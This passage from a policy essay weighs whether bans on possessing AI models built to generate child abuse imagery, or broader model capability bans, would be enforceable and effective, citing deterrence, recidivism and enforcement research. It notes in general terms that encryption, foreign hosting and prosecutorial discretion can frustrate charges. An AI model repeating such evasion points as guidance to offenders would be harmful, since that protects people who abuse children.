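Whether the offence covers a model may depend on which part of Britain the defendant lives in. The Scottish version, in the text published by the UK government, covers models for making photographs and images that look like photographs. It leaves out the "prohibited images" category that covers drawings in England and Wales. An adapter made for cartoon abuse images could therefore be illegal in England and Wales but fall outside the Scottish offence.

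Encryption may prevent a prosecution by keeping investigators from examining the file. British police can serve a notice requiring a suspect to give up a password, and refusal carries up to two years in prison, or five in cases about indecent images of children. American courts disagree about whether the constitutional protection against self-incrimination allows prosecutors to force a suspect to give up a password.

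Section 46A was still not in force in late August 2026, so no one could have been convicted under it by then. Tennessee's law has been in force for 17 months, but it is unclear whether prosecutors there have charged anyone under it. Even a published count of convictions would be an imperfect guide, because a prosecutor with evidence of both a model and thousands of images may charge only the images, or drop the model charge in return for a guilty plea.

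The number of investigators also limits enforcement. The UK government cites an estimate of up to 840,000 people in the country with a sexual interest in children, most of whom the authorities have not identified. The National Crime Agency has put arrests for online child abuse at roughly 1,000 a month. If nobody were arrested twice, that would be about 1.4% of the estimated group each year. Many people in that group may never commit an offence. A new law would let police bring another charge, but it would not give them more investigators.

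### Copies that nobody can recall

Suppose 1,000 people have a purpose-built adapter when a ban takes effect. Three hundred delete it, and police find seven of the other 700 (1%) in the first year. That leaves 693 copies, any one of which could supply everyone who deleted theirs. These numbers are invented, but police would have to become far better at finding private files before seizures removed more copies than voluntary deletion.

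Moving an adapter to a foreign server doesn't necessarily put its owner beyond British law, because section 46A covers what British nationals do abroad. Police may also be able to get the data. Since 2022, an agreement with the United States has let British authorities demand data directly from American companies when investigating offences with a maximum sentence of at least three years, which include the section 46A offence. The agreement doesn't help if the company cannot decrypt the file, or if the server is in a country that ignores British requests.

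Criminal laws can change what large companies supply, sometimes by more than legislators intended, but an anonymous forum for offenders has much less reason to change. IBTimes UK's *Sex Workers Blast UK Government's 'Diabolical' New Porn Ban* (2026) reports that platforms removed large amounts of content and tightened their reviews around new British restrictions on pornography. Performers feared that the law would criminalise consensual material. This is one news report, not a measurement, but it suggests that a site hosting adapters might respond to a ban by removing lawful adult ones too.

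### Whether people would obey

In a 2013 review of research on deterrence, the criminologist Daniel Nagin found much better evidence that people respond to the chance of getting caught than to the length of the sentence. A five-year maximum sentence may therefore not deter someone who thinks nobody will ever look at their disk.

Sweden's 2009 law on illegal file sharing is a useful comparison because music files are as easy to copy as weights. The law made it easier for copyright holders to identify people who shared files. Adrian Adermon and Che-Yuan Liang estimated that internet traffic fell by 16% and music sales rose by 36% in the first six months. The effect then disappeared, probably because there was little enforcement. Music fans could buy the same songs lawfully, whereas there is no lawful substitute for an abuse adapter.

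In an Australian experiment, Jeremy Prichard and colleagues built a fake website advertising "barely legal" pornography, which emphasises how young its adult performers look. They showed a warning to randomly selected visitors. About three-quarters of those who saw no warning tried to enter, compared with about half of those warned about legal consequences. This suggests that a well-publicised ban could deter some curious people who are about to download a model. However, the visitors had not gone looking for child abuse material, and committed offenders may react very differently.

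The record on drug possession is discouraging for supporters of a ban. Portugal stopped treating possession for personal use as a crime in 2001, and drug use didn't surge. Oregon did something similar in 2021 and restored criminal penalties in 2024. Studies disagree about whether overdose deaths rose as a result, partly because fentanyl was spreading through the state at the same time. But a ban on model weights may be easier to obey, because drug users often depend on a drug and must keep buying it, whereas someone who deletes an adapter only has to refrain from looking for another.

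The evidence is more encouraging for bans aimed at people who have already given cause for concern. April Zeoli and colleagues found in 2018 that American state laws barring people under domestic-violence restraining orders from having guns were associated with about 10% fewer killings of intimate partners. The study can't completely rule out other differences between states as the cause. One advantage of such laws is that a court already knows who the person is and can order him to hand over his gun. A British court did something similar with AI in 2024, when it banned a convicted sex offender from using image-generating tools for five years without police permission.

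### Whether viewing leads to abuse

If a ban reduced the number of people making and viewing these pictures, it might also prevent some children from being abused in person. The judges in *Anderegg* looked briefly at the research on this in a footnote that quotes three reports or studies, and called the results inconclusive (opinion reproduced by Law.co).

The US Sentencing Commission, a government body that studies federal sentences, reported in 2021 that 43.9% of possession offenders had engaged in "aggravating conduct" before or during their offence. The category includes contact abuse and sexual offences without physical contact. The Commission's data covered people already sentenced, with no comparison group of similar people who had never viewed the material. Some offenders may also have abused a child before they started collecting images.

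The share of online sexual offenders who have also abused a child is hard to know. In 2011 Michael Seto and colleagues combined earlier studies of men caught for online sexual offences, mostly involving child abuse images. About 12% had an official record of a contact offence, but in the six samples that used self-reports, 55% admitted one. Self-reports from men in treatment may not be representative of other offenders, but official records clearly miss many offences. In studies that followed online offenders for between 18 months and six years, only 2% were known to have committed a new contact offence, which also leaves out unreported abuse.

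The judges also quoted the Commission's 2012 report, which said that most research did not suggest that viewing causes sex offences when other risk factors are absent. And they quoted Kevin Williams and colleagues, who in 2009 thought it unclear whether deviant fantasies encourage people to act, replay things they have already done, or share a cause with the behaviour, such as a strong sex drive. That team surveyed male students, which can show that fantasy and behaviour occur together but provides little evidence about men who seek out child abuse images.

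The last quotation in the footnote, also from the Commission's 2012 report, is about offenders already assessed as low risk. How often they used pornography did not appear to predict new crimes. In a 2008 Canadian study, Drew Kingston and colleagues followed 341 male child abusers for up to 15 years after their release. Frequent use of pornography predicted reoffending mainly among the higher-risk men, but use of pornography with deviant content predicted it in every risk group, including the low-risk one. The content someone views may therefore matter more than the amount. However, the study relied on the men's own reports of what they viewed, and it included only men who had already abused a child.

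Milton Diamond and colleagues, however, reported in 2011 that recorded child sexual abuse in the Czech Republic fell after pornography became widely available there in 1989, even though possessing child abuse images remained legal until 2007. They suggested that such images might substitute for abuse. But the end of communist rule changed policing, reporting and much else in the same years, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the images.

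None of these studies tested AI-generated pictures. A generator might affect users differently from a fixed collection because they can request exactly what they want and keep escalating. It might also satisfy some users. We don't know which effect is larger.

Finding these holders could still protect children even if viewing abuse material causes no abuse. If many men who have this material have also abused a child, or are doing so now, a search that starts with a model may uncover that abuse. Police would have to find the holder and investigate what he has done. The benefit would be much smaller if they mostly found models on the computers of men they were already investigating for abuse.

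### What each kind of ban would achieve

A ban on purpose-built models would mainly deter people who want an adapter but would not train one themselves. That could be a large group, since most people would rather use a tool than make one. Some would switch to a general model or an online app, so the number of pictures might fall by less than the number of adapters. But a general model may be worse at reproducing a particular victim, so a ban that led people to delete adapters of Olivia would achieve something even if they made other pictures instead.

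A capability ban would be easier to enforce only in that police could identify unmodified copies of the popular general models. These models are public, so police could add their hashes to a database and check any computer they searched against it. But they would learn almost nothing about the owner from a match, and most of the people they caught would be like the illustrator or the language-model holder.

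The ban would also mostly deter people who pose no threat. Suppose a million people have a language model and ten of them want to use it in a deadly attack. If 90% of the others obey the ban but only one of the ten does, about 900,000 harmless people lose a useful tool and nine would-be attackers keep it. Someone prepared to risk a life sentence for mass murder is unlikely to be deterred by a five-year sentence for possessing a file. Supporters can answer that police might arrest one of the nine for possession before the attack, and that a single arrest could save thousands of lives. But police would need a reason to search his computer, and the evidence that gave them one might also support a charge of planning an attack.

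Counts of abuse images, such as those from the IWF, can't show how well either ban works, because the images come from many countries and many kinds of tool. For a ban on purpose-built models, the most useful figure would be the number of searches in which police found such a model but no illegal images. British police could record this from the day section 46A takes effect, along with what first led them to the holder and whether they then uncovered contact abuse.

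Records from a seized hosting site could show whether downloads in Tennessee fell after July 2025 compared with those in neighbouring states, although some users hide their location. The new EU directive may allow a better comparison if some member states criminalise possession of these models and others punish only makers and suppliers.

For a capability ban, investigators would need to establish for each attack whether the offender ran a model on his own computer, whether it gave him help he couldn't easily have got elsewhere, and whether he obtained the model before or after the ban.
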